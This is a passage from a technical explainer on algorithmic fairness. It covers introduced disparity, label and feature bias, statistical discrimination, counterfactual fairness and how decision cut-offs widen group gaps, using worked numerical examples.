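The blind model marks down statistics degrees because more women hold them, although the reviewers valued statistics as highly as mathematics. The model's introduced disparity of −1.28 looks like a good result and does not show this, so Ashurst and colleagues propose a finer measure to detect it.

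A path-specific effect, or PSE, is the change in an average outcome when we switch the attribute along chosen paths in the causal graph and hold it fixed along the rest. The path-specific introduced effect compares the size of this change in the predictions with its size in the labels:

|PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|

With men as the baseline, giving men the mix of degrees that women hold lowers the average blind prediction from 5.36 to 4.64. The same switch leaves the reviewers' average score at 6, because the reviewers value the degrees equally and still treat the applicants as men. The introduced effect along the path through the degree is therefore 0.72 − 0 = 0.72. Sex can affect the model's predictions only through the degree, so an auditor who considered degrees a legitimate criterion might approve the model even though the degree has become a partial stand-in for sex.

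This can happen with fair labels too. Suppose the reviewers aren't prejudiced but reward coding experience, which matters for the job and is more common among men. A model given only the degree will still mark down applicants with statistics degrees. Adding sex as an input would remove that penalty, but the model would then mark down women directly, including women who can code. If the model were given coding experience, it wouldn't need degree or sex as a stand-in.

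Some methods for making models fair remove the attribute's effect along paths that the developer considers unfair. Ashurst and colleagues warn that these methods can shift the effect onto a path that looks fair. They also show that such effects are difficult to rule out from a graph, since an incentive for a path-specific introduced effect is possible if and only if one of the chosen paths leads from the attribute through a requisite feature to the prediction. Measuring this effect typically requires knowing the causal graph, and sometimes the exact functions behind it, whereas measuring introduced disparity requires only group averages. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) similarly divides the accuracy lost by removing the attribute's influence into a part for each kind of path.

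### Biased features and biased labels

The prejudiced reviewers and the fair reviewers who reward coding can produce the same average scores for each sex and degree. The identity then gives the same gaps in both cases, although the label gap is unjust only when the reviewers are prejudiced. A developer has to know how the labels came about to decide whether supplying the attribute is an improvement.

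*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) distinguishes feature bias, error in the inputs, from label bias, error in the recorded outcome. Suppose a black and a white defendant have made the same number of drug sales and pose the same risk, but police have arrested the black defendant more often. A model that uses past arrests but not race will rate the black defendant as riskier. If the labels are accurate, a model that also receives race can learn to give his drug arrests less weight. If the label is a future drug arrest, the model learns whom the police tend to arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

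A dataset can have both faults. Suppose the examiners on the music course wrongly fail one in five of the women who should pass the final test. The recorded pass rate is then 40% for women and 50% for men, although the true rates are equal. The aware model reproduces this gap of 0.10, while the blind model has a gap of about 0.037. In this example, including sex as an input narrows the gap only if the examiners wrongly fail fewer than about 8% of the women who should pass.

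Label bias can also mean that an extra input, which would usually improve accuracy, reduces it. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, studied models that learn from a recorded stand-in for the true outcome. They showed that including an extra feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, among people with the same values of the other features, its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs. The theorem requires predictions that are linear in the extra feature, which is always true for a two-valued attribute.

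Their main example compares two people with the same arrest record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. If neighbourhood itself has little influence on offending, that person is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise that person's predicted risk when it should lower it. Past arrests are a collider, like the initial music test, but the correction that worked there fails here because policing also affects the label.

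### How much label bias a blind model passes on

Blinding gives some protection against biased labels, but the protection weakens as the features become more revealing. Suppose prejudice adds b to the difference between the groups' average labels, and that within each group it is unrelated to the features. The gap in the blind predictions then changes by

b × Var(e(X)) / (p(1 − p))

The fraction multiplying b is the share of the variation in the attribute that the features explain. For the degrees it is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, so the blind model reproduces 36% of the reviewers' two-point penalty, giving the gap of 0.72, while an aware model reproduces all of it.

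Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, proved a related result and tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth, then artificially raised men's scores and lowered women's. Their blind models received each applicant's essays, letters, résumé and transcripts as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. The researchers compared predictions for male and female versions of the same application and estimated that the models passed on about 91% of the artificial difference. When men gained 2.5 points on average and women lost 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20%.

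Removing names, pronouns and similar cues only partly hid gender. A model trained to recognise gender from the original embeddings ranked a random man and a random woman correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 81.2% after the removal. Leaving out the attribute therefore gives little protection against biased labels for models that take rich text as input.

Islev and colleagues got better results when they replaced the embeddings with a narrower set of features, 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. Predictions for male and female versions of an application then hardly differed, and the share of women in the top 20% stayed stable even under heavy label bias. The researchers caution that biased labels can still distort the weights. If women do more public service, for example, a model might learn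 to undervalue it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also reports that label bias affected fairness less as the features most correlated with the attribute were removed one at a time, leaving weaker proxies.

### Bias in who receives a label

Prejudice can also determine which people have a label, and this can have the opposite effect. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider police who search pedestrians for contraband and require less suspicion before searching black pedestrians. The officers notice behaviour that the data do not record. Because they search black pedestrians who behave less suspiciously, a smaller share of those searches finds contraband. An aware model trained on the results of the searches then predicts a lower risk for black pedestrians, and the prediction falls as the prejudice grows.

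The reversal depends on the label the model is trained to predict. If developers instead train it to predict whom the police will search, or assume that everyone the police did not search was carrying no contraband, the predicted risk for black pedestrians rises with police prejudice. Rambachan and Roth found both patterns in simulations based on New York's stop-and-frisk records. The same results hold without race as an input if the other features reveal race completely. If they reveal it only partly, more prejudice can move the gap in either direction.

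### Accuracy and the unfairness budget

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, connect group differences to accuracy. They consider any score that is calibrated over the whole population, so that the average label among all the people with a given score equals that score. A step in their proof, divided by p(1 − p), gives

gap(scores) = gap(labels) − E[Cov(Y, A | score)] / (p(1 − p))

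This identity has the same form as the one for blind models, but it compares people with the same score instead of the same features. It therefore covers models that aren't optimal, as long as their scores are calibrated overall. To apply it, an auditor needs only the scores, the labels and each person's group. Any change in the gap comes from miscalibration within groups, where people with the same score have different average labels depending on their group.

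Their main result also includes imbalance, the difference in average score between members of the two groups who have the same label. For yes-or-no labels,

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)]

where both terms on the left are weighted sums. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the total unfairness budget. It shrinks as accuracy improves, so a feature that makes predictions more accurate also reduces the total. In tests on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total as well. With labels that take more than two values the link is looser, and a more accurate model can have a larger budget.

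The budget is a poor guide to whether a model should receive the attribute. Its terms can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. On the music course, equal pass rates make the budget zero for every calibrated score. The blind model still introduces a disparity of 0.04, but its miscalibration of about 0.010 offsets an imbalance of about −0.010. The budget is also calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. In the degrees example, the aware model predicts every reviewer's score exactly, so the total is zero even though women lose two points to prejudice. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness from badly measured features or labels.

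### Telling the two kinds of bias apart

Checking a model against its recorded labels will not reveal label bias. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated to one group's biased labels as the bias grew, while its calibration to the true labels got steadily worse. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes the same problem in a diabetes model that used race and ethnicity as inputs but was trained on doctors' diagnoses.

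Evidence from outside the dataset can help show which labels are safer to use. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite research showing that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes matches victims' reports and surveys in which people report their own offences. Drug arrests fall disproportionately on black and Hispanic offenders. An arrest for violence is therefore a safer label than a drug arrest. Loan default is safer still, because the recorded event is the one the lender wants to predict.

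If measuring the true outcome for everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a subset, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which features help predict that outcome. Where nobody can observe the true outcome, they recommend simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the choice of features changes. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that researchers often acknowledge possible label bias but rarely measure it. The paper adapts signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to test human judgements for bias when some correct answers are available. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) takes several candidate labels, such as a patient's medical costs and number of chronic conditions, and compares them by race.

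A developer can also add relevant features and see whether d(X) shrinks. Before Islev and colleagues altered any scores, their model rated the female version of an application 0.67 points above the male version on average. The difference almost vanished when they gave the model a broader set of features, which suggests that the embeddings had left out relevant information and that the officers' scores were not biased in favor of women.

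The two explanations are hard to tell apart without such a check. Amazon's internal hiring algorithm penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", and the usual explanation is that it learned from biased hiring records. Islev and colleagues point out that the same penalty could arise if the model lacked job-relevant features correlated with gender.

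## Who gains and who loses within each group

An optimal model that receives the sensitive attribute gets each group's average right. But two models with the same group averages can give the same person very different predictions, so adding the attribute can help some members of a group and harm others.

### The music students one by one

When the music school adds sex as an input, every student's prediction changes.

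| Students | Number per 1,000 of that sex | Blind model | Aware model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who failed the initial test | 525 | 0.095 | 0.136 | +0.041 |
| Women who passed it | 475 | 0.905 | 0.903 | −0.002 |
| Men who failed it | 475 | 0.095 | 0.050 | −0.045 |
| Men who passed it | 525 | 0.905 | 0.907 | +0.002 |

Giving the model gender as an input lowers the prediction for women who passed the initial test, because 25 of the 475 women who passed have low aptitude, compared with 25 of the 525 men who passed. Ashurst and colleagues note that able women who passed may find this unfair, even though the increase for women who failed outweighs the decrease.

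About nine tenths of the total increase goes to low-aptitude women, whom the bias never hurt and whose real chance of passing the final test is 5%. Only 50 of the 525 women who failed have high aptitude, but the model's inputs do not distinguish them from the other 475, so it raises all 525 predictions.

Average predictions by aptitude show how the aware model closes the overall gap:

| Aptitude | Women, blind | Men, blind | Women, aware | Men, aware |
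|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.907 |
| Low | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.174 | 0.093 |

High-aptitude women are 0.081 behind high-aptitude men under both models. With sex as an input, the overall averages for women and men match only because low-aptitude women are now 0.081 ahead of low-aptitude men.

### Noisy signals

The initial test separates high from low aptitude less well for women than for men. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1970s, when Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed theories of statistical discrimination. In these theories, an unprejudiced employer treats applicants differently by group because group membership helps predict skill. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes two possible reasons in Phelps's approach: the groups may differ in average skill, or a credential such as education may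 be a less informative sign of skill in one group.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, use a simple model. A worker's skill q varies normally around the group's mean α. The employer sees only a test score y = q + u, where u is a normally distributed error with mean zero, unrelated to skill. The best estimate of the worker's skill is

q̂ = (1 − γ)α + γy, where γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

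The number γ is the test's reliability, which is 1 for a test without error and close to 0 for one that is nearly all noise. The estimate is a weighted average of the group's mean and the worker's own score, so the noisier the test, the closer the estimate is to the group's mean. An optimal aware model trained with squared error would make the same estimate.

Suppose two groups of equal size each have a mean skill of 50 and a skill variance of 100. The test's error variance is 25 in group 0 and 100 in group 1, so γ is 0.8 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1.

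| Test score | Aware estimate, group 0 | Aware estimate, group 1 | Blind estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 34 | 40 | 37.5 |

Giving the model the attribute lowers the estimates of high scorers in group 1 and raises those of low scorers. It does the opposite in group 0. Both groups average 50 under either model, so the blind model introduces no disparity here. Adding the attribute changes only which members of each group get higher estimates.

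Phelps mostly assumed that the test was more reliable for black workers than for white workers, which would favour black high scorers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible because the SAT had predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students.

The same imbalance appears among people of equal skill. A worker with true skill q receives an average estimate of (1 − γ)α + γq, so workers with a skill of 70 average 66 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. Aigner and Cain define group discrimination as average pay out of proportion to average productivity, and regard errors about individuals as inevitable when tests are imperfect. By their definition, this is not group discrimination, because the six points that unskilled workers in group 1 gain offset the six that skilled workers lose, although the skilled workers are still worse off than their equals in group 0.

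If the groups differ in average skill, equally skilled members of different groups can expect different estimates. Suppose the mean skills are 50 and 44, and γ is 0.5 in both groups. The average estimate for each group is correct, but every member of the second group can expect an estimate three points below that of an equally skilled member of the first. Aigner and Cain argue that paying equal wages for equal scores would, in this case, discriminate against the more productive group. In their view, the injustice occurs earlier, in unequal schooling and other disadvantages that workers bring to the labour market.

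### When the averages stop balancing

Average pay matches average skill only if employers pay workers their expected productivity. Aigner and Cain also consider a risk-averse employer who deducts an amount proportional to Var(q)(1 − γ), the remaining uncertainty about a worker's skill. In the example with equal means, this uncertainty is 20 for group 0 and 50 for group 1. If the employer deducts a tenth of it, group 1 earns three points less on average despite being equally skilled. A lender that subtracted a similar safety margin from an aware model's scores would create the same kind of gap, even if the scores introduced no disparity.

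Aigner and Cain doubted that employers' caution could explain pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30% between black and white workers with the same years of schooling. Large firms can absorb the risk of a few bad hires, and less cautious employers would bid up the wages of underpaid workers. A large pay penalty would also make it profitable to develop tests that work better for the underpaid group.

Mistaken beliefs can also upset the balance. If an employer misjudges a group's mean, a share 1 − γ of the error enters every estimate for that group, so estimates are furthest off when the test is noisiest. The error can favor the group with the noisier test. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) compares two equally skilled groups, one with fully informative signals and one with signals that reveal nothing. Employers pay the second group entirely according to their beliefs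 about it, so if they overrate that group, its members earn more on average than members of the first.

Aigner and Cain expected competition to eliminate such mistakes, but a belief can also become true because employers act on it. In Arrow's approach, employers who think nobody in a group is skilled hire none of its members, who then have no reason to acquire skills. An optimal aware model trained on the resulting records would be right about the group's average and introduce no disparity, even though the employers' belief had produced the difference between groups.

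### The objection to judging people by their group

Many people object to group-based estimates even when the averages are correct. The economist Lester Thurow wrote in 1975 that statistical discrimination occurs whenever someone judges a person on the group's average characteristics "rather than upon his or her own characteristics". Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius likewise classed stereotyping as discrimination even when the employer is right about the average. On this view, the aware music model is unfair to a woman who passed the initial test, because it scores her lower than a man with the same result on the basis of other women's aptitude.

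Aigner and Cain reply by asking what counts as a person's own characteristic. A test score also groups a person with everyone who has that score, and the employer judges the person by how that group performs. A firm that pays all college graduates according to their average productivity underpays the most productive ones. Removing sex from the music model puts each woman in a larger group that includes all the men with the same result, so the predictions still aren't individual.

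This reply answers the claim that generalising is wrong in itself, but not the narrower objection that generalising by sex or race is worse than generalising by test score. Students can raise a test score by preparing, but they can't change their sex that way. If schools, employers and lenders all generalise by the same trait, the same people may lose each time, whereas errors based on different tests are more likely to affect different people. Some legal rules make a similar distinction between kinds of generalisation.

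A second reply is that a blind model can also judge people by sex or race, through proxies. In the example of the penalised degree, the blind model predicts 4.4 for a man with a statistics degree, whom the reviewers gave a 6, and 5.6 for a woman with a mathematics degree, whom they gave a 4. Hiding sex moves part of the penalty from women to people who studied the subject most women studied, including some men. This weakens the case for blindness as a way to treat people as individuals, but it doesn't show that an aware model does so.

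In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Onuchic (2022) reports András Tilcsik's argument that learning about statistical discrimination can lead people to see stereotyping as useful and acceptable. Onuchic responds that only some theories make unequal treatment look efficient. In Arrow's theory, it is a wasteful failure of coordination. In others, the outcome depends on how employers learn. In one model she describes, small early differences in treatment correct themselves when employers learn from good news about workers but compound when they learn from bad news.

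Employers can often choose what information to collect, and better information reduces the weight on the group's mean. If group 1 took two tests with independent errors, averaging the scores would halve the error variance to 50 and raise γ from 0.5 to 0.67. The estimate for someone who averaged 70 would rise from 60 to 63.3. With a perfect test, the group's mean would drop out of the formula, and the attribute would not improve an aware model's estimates.

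### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, turns part of the individual objection into a formal test. When we imagine a person with a different sensitive attribute, any features that the attribute influences change with it, and everything else stays the same. If Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would then have received, the model is counterfactually fair when

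P(Ŷ(a′) = ŷ | inputs, A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | inputs, A = a)

for every prediction ŷ, every set of inputs and every pair of attribute values a and a′.

Deleting the attribute doesn't guarantee that a person's prediction would stay the same if their attribute were different, because the remaining inputs may depend on it. On the music course, suppose sex affects only the initial test, which some able women fail but would have passed as men. If 1,000 women had been men, the blind model's prediction would have changed only for the 50 able women who failed, from 0.095 to 0.905. Giving the model each student's sex removes the introduced disparity, but the prediction would then have changed for all 1,000. It would have gone from 0.903 to 0.907 for women who passed, and from 0.136 to 0.050 for low-aptitude women who failed.

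The conflict isn't inevitable. In the linear version of the music course, the aware prediction depends only on aptitude, so it meets both standards.

Everitt and colleagues showed when training pushes a model towards counterfactual unfairness. An attribute has a response incentive if, for every optimal predictor, some change to the attribute would change the prediction. They proved that all optimal predictors are counterfactually unfair if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. A causal graph shows whether such an incentive is possible:

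1. Delete the arrow into the prediction from every input that is not requisite.
2. Look for a path that follows the arrows from the attribute to the prediction. A response incentive is possible if and only if one remains.

In the example of the university that predicts grades, gender has no bearing on grades, so the first step deletes its arrow. The path race → high school → predicted grade remains, so the graph allows a response incentive for race but not for gender.

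Race can have a response incentive here even though it has no value of information. Under an expectation-matching loss, there is an incentive to introduce disparity only if race has value of information, so a model can meet one standard and fail the other.

In the university example, suppose students from a well-funded school have an average grade of 70 and students from a poorer school have an average of 60. If 80% of one racial group and 40% of another attended the well-funded school, the groups' average grades are 68 and 64. A model that predicts 70 or 60 according to school reproduces both averages, so it introduces no disparity. But it is counterfactually unfair, because some students at the poorer school would have attended the well-funded one, and received a prediction of 70, if their race had been different.

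The reverse can happen when the attribute and a feature share a cause. Suppose the place where people's parents settled influences both their first language and their home town, but their language doesn't affect where they live. A model uses only the town to predict who will pass a written driving test in English.

| Group | Share in northern town | Pass rate, north | Pass rate, south | Overall pass rate |
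|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Other speakers | 80% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

With groups of equal size, the best blind model predicts 0.852 in the north and 0.788 in the south. Its average prediction is 0.801 for native speakers and 0.839 for the others, a disparity of 0.038, although the labels have no disparity. The model is counterfactually fair, because a different first language would not have changed which town anyone lives in. Adding first language as an input removes the disparity, but each person's prediction would then change by 0.06 if their first language were different.

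### A loan market in which blindness harms everyone

Withholding the attribute can leave both groups and the decision-maker worse off. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) constructs an example of this in which a bank sees one yes-or-no feature of each applicant, and the feature has opposite meanings in the two groups. It gives parenthood as a real feature of this kind, since having children goes with longer working hours for men and shorter hours for women.

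Each combination of group and feature covers a quarter of applicants, with these repayment rates:

| Group | Feature = 0 | Feature = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose the bank earns 2 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it profits only if the chance of repayment is above 3/5. An aware bank lends to the half of each group with a repayment rate of 2/3 and earns an average of 1/3 per loan. A blind bank sees a repayment rate of 1/2 at every value of the feature, so it would lose an average of 1/2 per loan and lends to nobody. Half of each group loses access to credit, the bank loses its profit, and the other half of each group is still rejected.

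Introduced disparity does not reflect this harm. Half of each group repays, and both models give each group an average score of one half, so the measure is zero with or without the attribute.

The result depends on how much the bank earns on a repaid loan and loses on a default. If these amounts were 3 and 2, the bank would lend at any repayment rate above 2/5, and a blind bank would accept everyone. The blind bank would make twice as many loans as one that used the attribute, but its profit per applicant would be 1/2 instead of 2/3. Two thirds of the additional borrowers would default.

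## What happens when scores become yes-or-no decisions

The bank in Ben-Porat and colleagues' loan market either lends or refuses. Employers, universities and courts often decide similarly, accepting everyone whose score reaches a cut-off. Giving the model the sensitive attribute makes each group's average score match its average outcome, but the gap in the decisions depends only on the share of each group that reaches the cut-off.

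### How a cut-off breaks the guarantee

In the hiring test, an employer with a cut-off of 0.5 invites every mathematician and no statistician. Most of the men studied mathematics and most of the women statistics, so a gap of 0.012 in the labels becomes 0.6 in the decisions. Adding sex as an input does not reduce the gap, because women and men with the same degree pass at the same rate and the aware model's scores are therefore identical to the blind model's.

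With a cut-off of 0.48, the employer would invite everyone and there would be no gap. That rule is wrong for 50% of applicants, while the cut-off of 0.5 is wrong for 49%. The higher cut-off therefore improves accuracy by one percentage point and creates a gap of 60 points.

In the music test, sex changes the scores but changes no decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. At other cut-offs, the aware model's decisions can be much less equal than the blind model's.

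| Cut-off | Women accepted, blind | Men accepted, blind | Women accepted, aware | Men accepted, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 0.10 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 0.50 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.904 | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0% | 52.5% |

Among students who failed the initial test, the aware model gives women a score of 0.136 and men 0.050. With a cut-off of 0.10, the school therefore accepts every woman but only the men who passed. Among students who passed, women score 0.903 and men 0.907, so with a cut-off of 0.904 the school rejects every woman. The aware model's average score is 0.5 for both sexes in every row.

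Plecko and Bareinboim give an example in which sex is the model's only input. A company has hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would hire all the men and none of the women, so the gap would grow from 2 to 100 percentage points.

The gap in the decisions can't be inferred from the gap in the scores. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the two can differ by almost 1, and that no constant multiplier converts one into the other. The gap in the scores can also be the larger of the two. If everyone in one group scores 0.55, everyone in the other scores 0.95, and the cutoff is 0.5, the gap in the scores is 0.4, but everyone gets a yes, so the gap in the decisions is 0.

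### The margin complement

Plecko and Bareinboim measure the effect of a cut-off with a quantity they call the margin complement. For a person with score S and a cut-off t, it is

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

The first term is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 if it does not, so M is how much the cut-off raises or lowers the person's score. In the example with sex as the only input, M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman.

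Each person's decision equals S + M, so the gap in the decisions is the gap in S plus the gap in M. If S comes from an optimal aware model trained with an expectation-matching loss, its gap equals the gap in the labels, and

gap(decisions) = gap(labels) + gap(M)

Subtracting women's averages from men's gives:

- Sex as the only input: 1 = 0.02 + 0.98
- Hiring test: 0.6 = 0.012 + 0.588
- Music test: 0.05 = 0 + 0.05

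The second term can also offset the first. Suppose a lender knows only that one group repays 95% of the time and another 85%, and it lends to anyone with a score above 0.6. It approves everybody, so the gap in M is −0.10 and cancels the gap in the labels. Plecko and Bareinboim call this bias amelioration, and they call the opposite case bias amplification.

### Splitting the gap by causal path

The same sum applies to each causal path. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish a direct effect of the attribute, an indirect effect through variables it influences, such as qualifications, and a "spurious" effect through variables associated with it that it does not influence, such as age. The decision still equals S + M if we imagine changing a person's attribute or qualifications, so each path's effect on the decision is its effect on S plus its effect on M. If the model receives all these variables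 and no hidden common causes distort the comparison, each path's effect on the optimal S equals its effect on the real outcome. Each path's contribution to the decision gap therefore has a part inherited from the outcome and a part added by the cut-off.

To illustrate this, they add a qualification, W, to the hiring example. Suppose W is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among women and from λ to 1 + λ among men. With X = 1 for men and X = 0 for women, the chance of being hired is

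0.1 + αX + βW

where α is the direct advantage of being a man and β is the value of the qualification. To reach a score of 0.5, a woman needs W of at least 0.4/β and a man needs at least (0.4 − α)/β. The shares above the cut-off are then

- Women: 1 − 0.4/β
- Men: 1 + λ − (0.4 − α)/β

so the gap in the decisions is α/β + λ. The gap in the labels is α + βλ, which means the cut-off has multiplied it by 1/β. (This holds while the label gap is at most 0.4. Beyond that, every man is already above the cut-off.) Within each sex, the scores are spread evenly over a range of width β. The narrower the range, the more people sit close to the cut-off, and the more of them a small difference between the sexes carries across it.

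The paper describes W as a PhD that an applicant either has or lacks, but its formula requires a continuous qualification like the one above. If W is a PhD held by half of women and a share 0.5 + λ of men, and α is below 0.4, the company hires all applicants with a PhD and no others, so the gap in the decisions is λ. The two versions compare as follows when α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

| Path | Inherited from the outcome | Added by the cut-off, continuous W | Added by the cut-off, PhD or not |
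|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Through W | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

When the qualification is continuous, the cut-off doubles the gap from 0.10 to 0.20. When the qualification is a PhD, the total gap stays at 0.10, but only because the cut-off removes the direct effect and doubles the indirect one, so an audit that measures only the total would not detect either change.

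### Three datasets

Plecko and Bareinboim applied the decomposition to three real datasets, with an invented use of the model in each case.

The first dataset, MIMIC-IV, holds records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The model predicted which patients would die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than 10 days, and the highest-scoring half would stay in the most acute unit. After adjustment for age, sex, chronic illness, diagnosis and several measures of severity, Black patients were less likely than white patients to be selected. Both the outcome and the cut-off contributed to this difference, the direct effect, but the cut-off contributed substantially only for a small minority of patients. The paper describes the negative indirect and spurious effects as favouring Black patients, but by its own definitions negative values favour white patients, so the direction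 of these effects is unclear.

The second dataset, COMPAS, covers defendants in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict reoffending within two years and detain anyone whose predicted risk was above 50%. Race had a statistically significant direct effect on the commercial risk score but not on recorded reoffending. The cut-off contributed to disparity along all three paths.

The third analysis used 2018 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In its hypothetical scenario, a government department gave a starting bonus to everyone whose predicted chance was above 50%. The direct effect favoured men in the outcome, and the cut-off added to that advantage. Men also benefited through variables such as education and type of work, but the cut-off added nothing statistically significant to this indirect advantage.

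These analyses suggest that cut-offs add to group differences in realistic data as well as in constructed examples. They are weaker evidence of discrimination, because any relevant group difference missing from the data can appear as a direct effect.

### Weak and strong business necessity

US employment law sometimes allows a practice with an unequal effect if the employer can show a business necessity for it. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), Plecko and Bareinboim translate this into a rule for causal paths from the sensitive attribute. The attribute's effect on the prediction through a path should equal its effect on the real outcome through that path if business necessity covers it, and should be zero otherwise.

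That rule leaves open how much a cut-off may add, so they later proposed two forms of business necessity:

- Under weak necessity, the score may reproduce the path's effect on the outcome, but the cut-off must add nothing.
- Under strong necessity, the score may reproduce that effect, and the cut-off may add any amount.

If the degree counts as a business necessity in the hiring test, the weak form allows a gap of 0.012 and the strong form allows the full 0.6. A regulator who approves the use of a feature without choosing between the two forms hasn't decided whether most of the gap is allowed.

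The paper's checking procedure does not match these definitions. For strong necessity, it requires the path's effect on the score to equal its effect on the decision, which would rule out any contribution from the cut-off.

### Deciding by lottery

Ashurst and colleagues note that randomising the decisions preserves their result. If a decision-maker accepts each person with a probability equal to that person's score, each group's expected acceptance rate equals its average score. The expected value of M is then zero for everyone, which also satisfies weak business necessity.

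A lottery is less accurate than a cut-off. For a person with score s, a lottery is wrong with probability 2s(1 − s), while a cut-off of 0.5 is wrong with probability s or 1 − s, whichever is smaller. In the hiring test, switching to a lottery raises the error rate only from 49% to 49.98%, because every score is close to one half. In the music test with the aware model, it raises the error rate from 9.5% to 17.0%. A lottery can at most double the error rate, and it comes close to doing so when the scores are near 0 or 1.

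A lottery's errors can also be expensive. In the loan market where the bank earns 2 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, an aware bank with a cut-off makes an average profit of 1/6 per applicant. With a lottery it would lose 1/9 per applicant, because it would lend to a third of the people who probably won't repay. The lottery would not narrow a gap in approval rates either, because the cut-off already approves both groups at the same rate.

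A lottery matches the averages only in expectation. If 100 women and 100 men all have a score of 0.5, the difference between their acceptance rates has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends weighted lotteries on other grounds. When more people deserve a good than can receive it, giving each of them a chance respects their claims. A fixed rule also treats the predictions as more certain than they are. The first argument suits school places or housing better than detention, where a lottery would lock up some people with a low predicted risk and release others with a high one.

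### Keeping the output continuous

Some decisions need no cut-off. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of how much an insurer pays a customer. If the payment equals the model's prediction, the groups' average payments differ by exactly as much as their average labels do.

Equal average scores guarantee equal average payments only if the payment rises in a straight line with the score. If the music school awards each student a grant of $1,000 times the aware model's score, women and men both receive $500 on average. If it instead rewards promise more steeply, paying $1,000 times the square of the score, women average about $397 and men about $433. Men's scores are more spread out because the initial test is more informative about them, and when two groups have the same average score, the group with more spread-out scores has a higher average square.

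People can also turn a continuous score into a yes-or-no decision later. If a manager receives scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and interviews only the first applicant, the gap returns, even though the model has no cut-off.

### Separate cut-offs

A decision-maker can instead set a different cut-off for each group. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the most accurate rule that keeps the gap in the decisions within a chosen limit. If group 1 makes up a share p of the population, the rule accepts people whose aware score exceeds

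- 1/2 + t/(2p) in group 1
- 1/2 − t/(2(1 − p)) in group 0

where t is the smallest adjustment, positive or negative, that meets the limit. The smaller group's cut-off moves further, because changing its acceptance rate by one percentage point means changing fewer decisions. Setting the limit to the size of the label gap gives the most accurate decisions that introduce no disparity.

When many people share a score, the decision-maker may have to choose among them at random. On the music course, the cut-off for women falls to 0.136, and the school accepts 50 of the 525 women who failed the initial test. In the hiring test, the employer can keep the men's cut-off and invite 73.5% of the women who studied statistics.

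| Way of deciding | Hiring gap | Hiring errors | Music gap | Music errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.5 | 0.6 | 49.0% | 0.05 | 9.5% |
| Lottery by score | 0.012 | 49.98% | 0 | 17.0% |
| Separate cut-offs, with random choice among ties | 0.012 | 49.6% | 0 | 11.3% |

Separate cut-offs reduce accuracy less than a lottery does because they change only the decisions that were closest to going the other way. Zeng and colleagues also proved that the trade-off is convex, so each further equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

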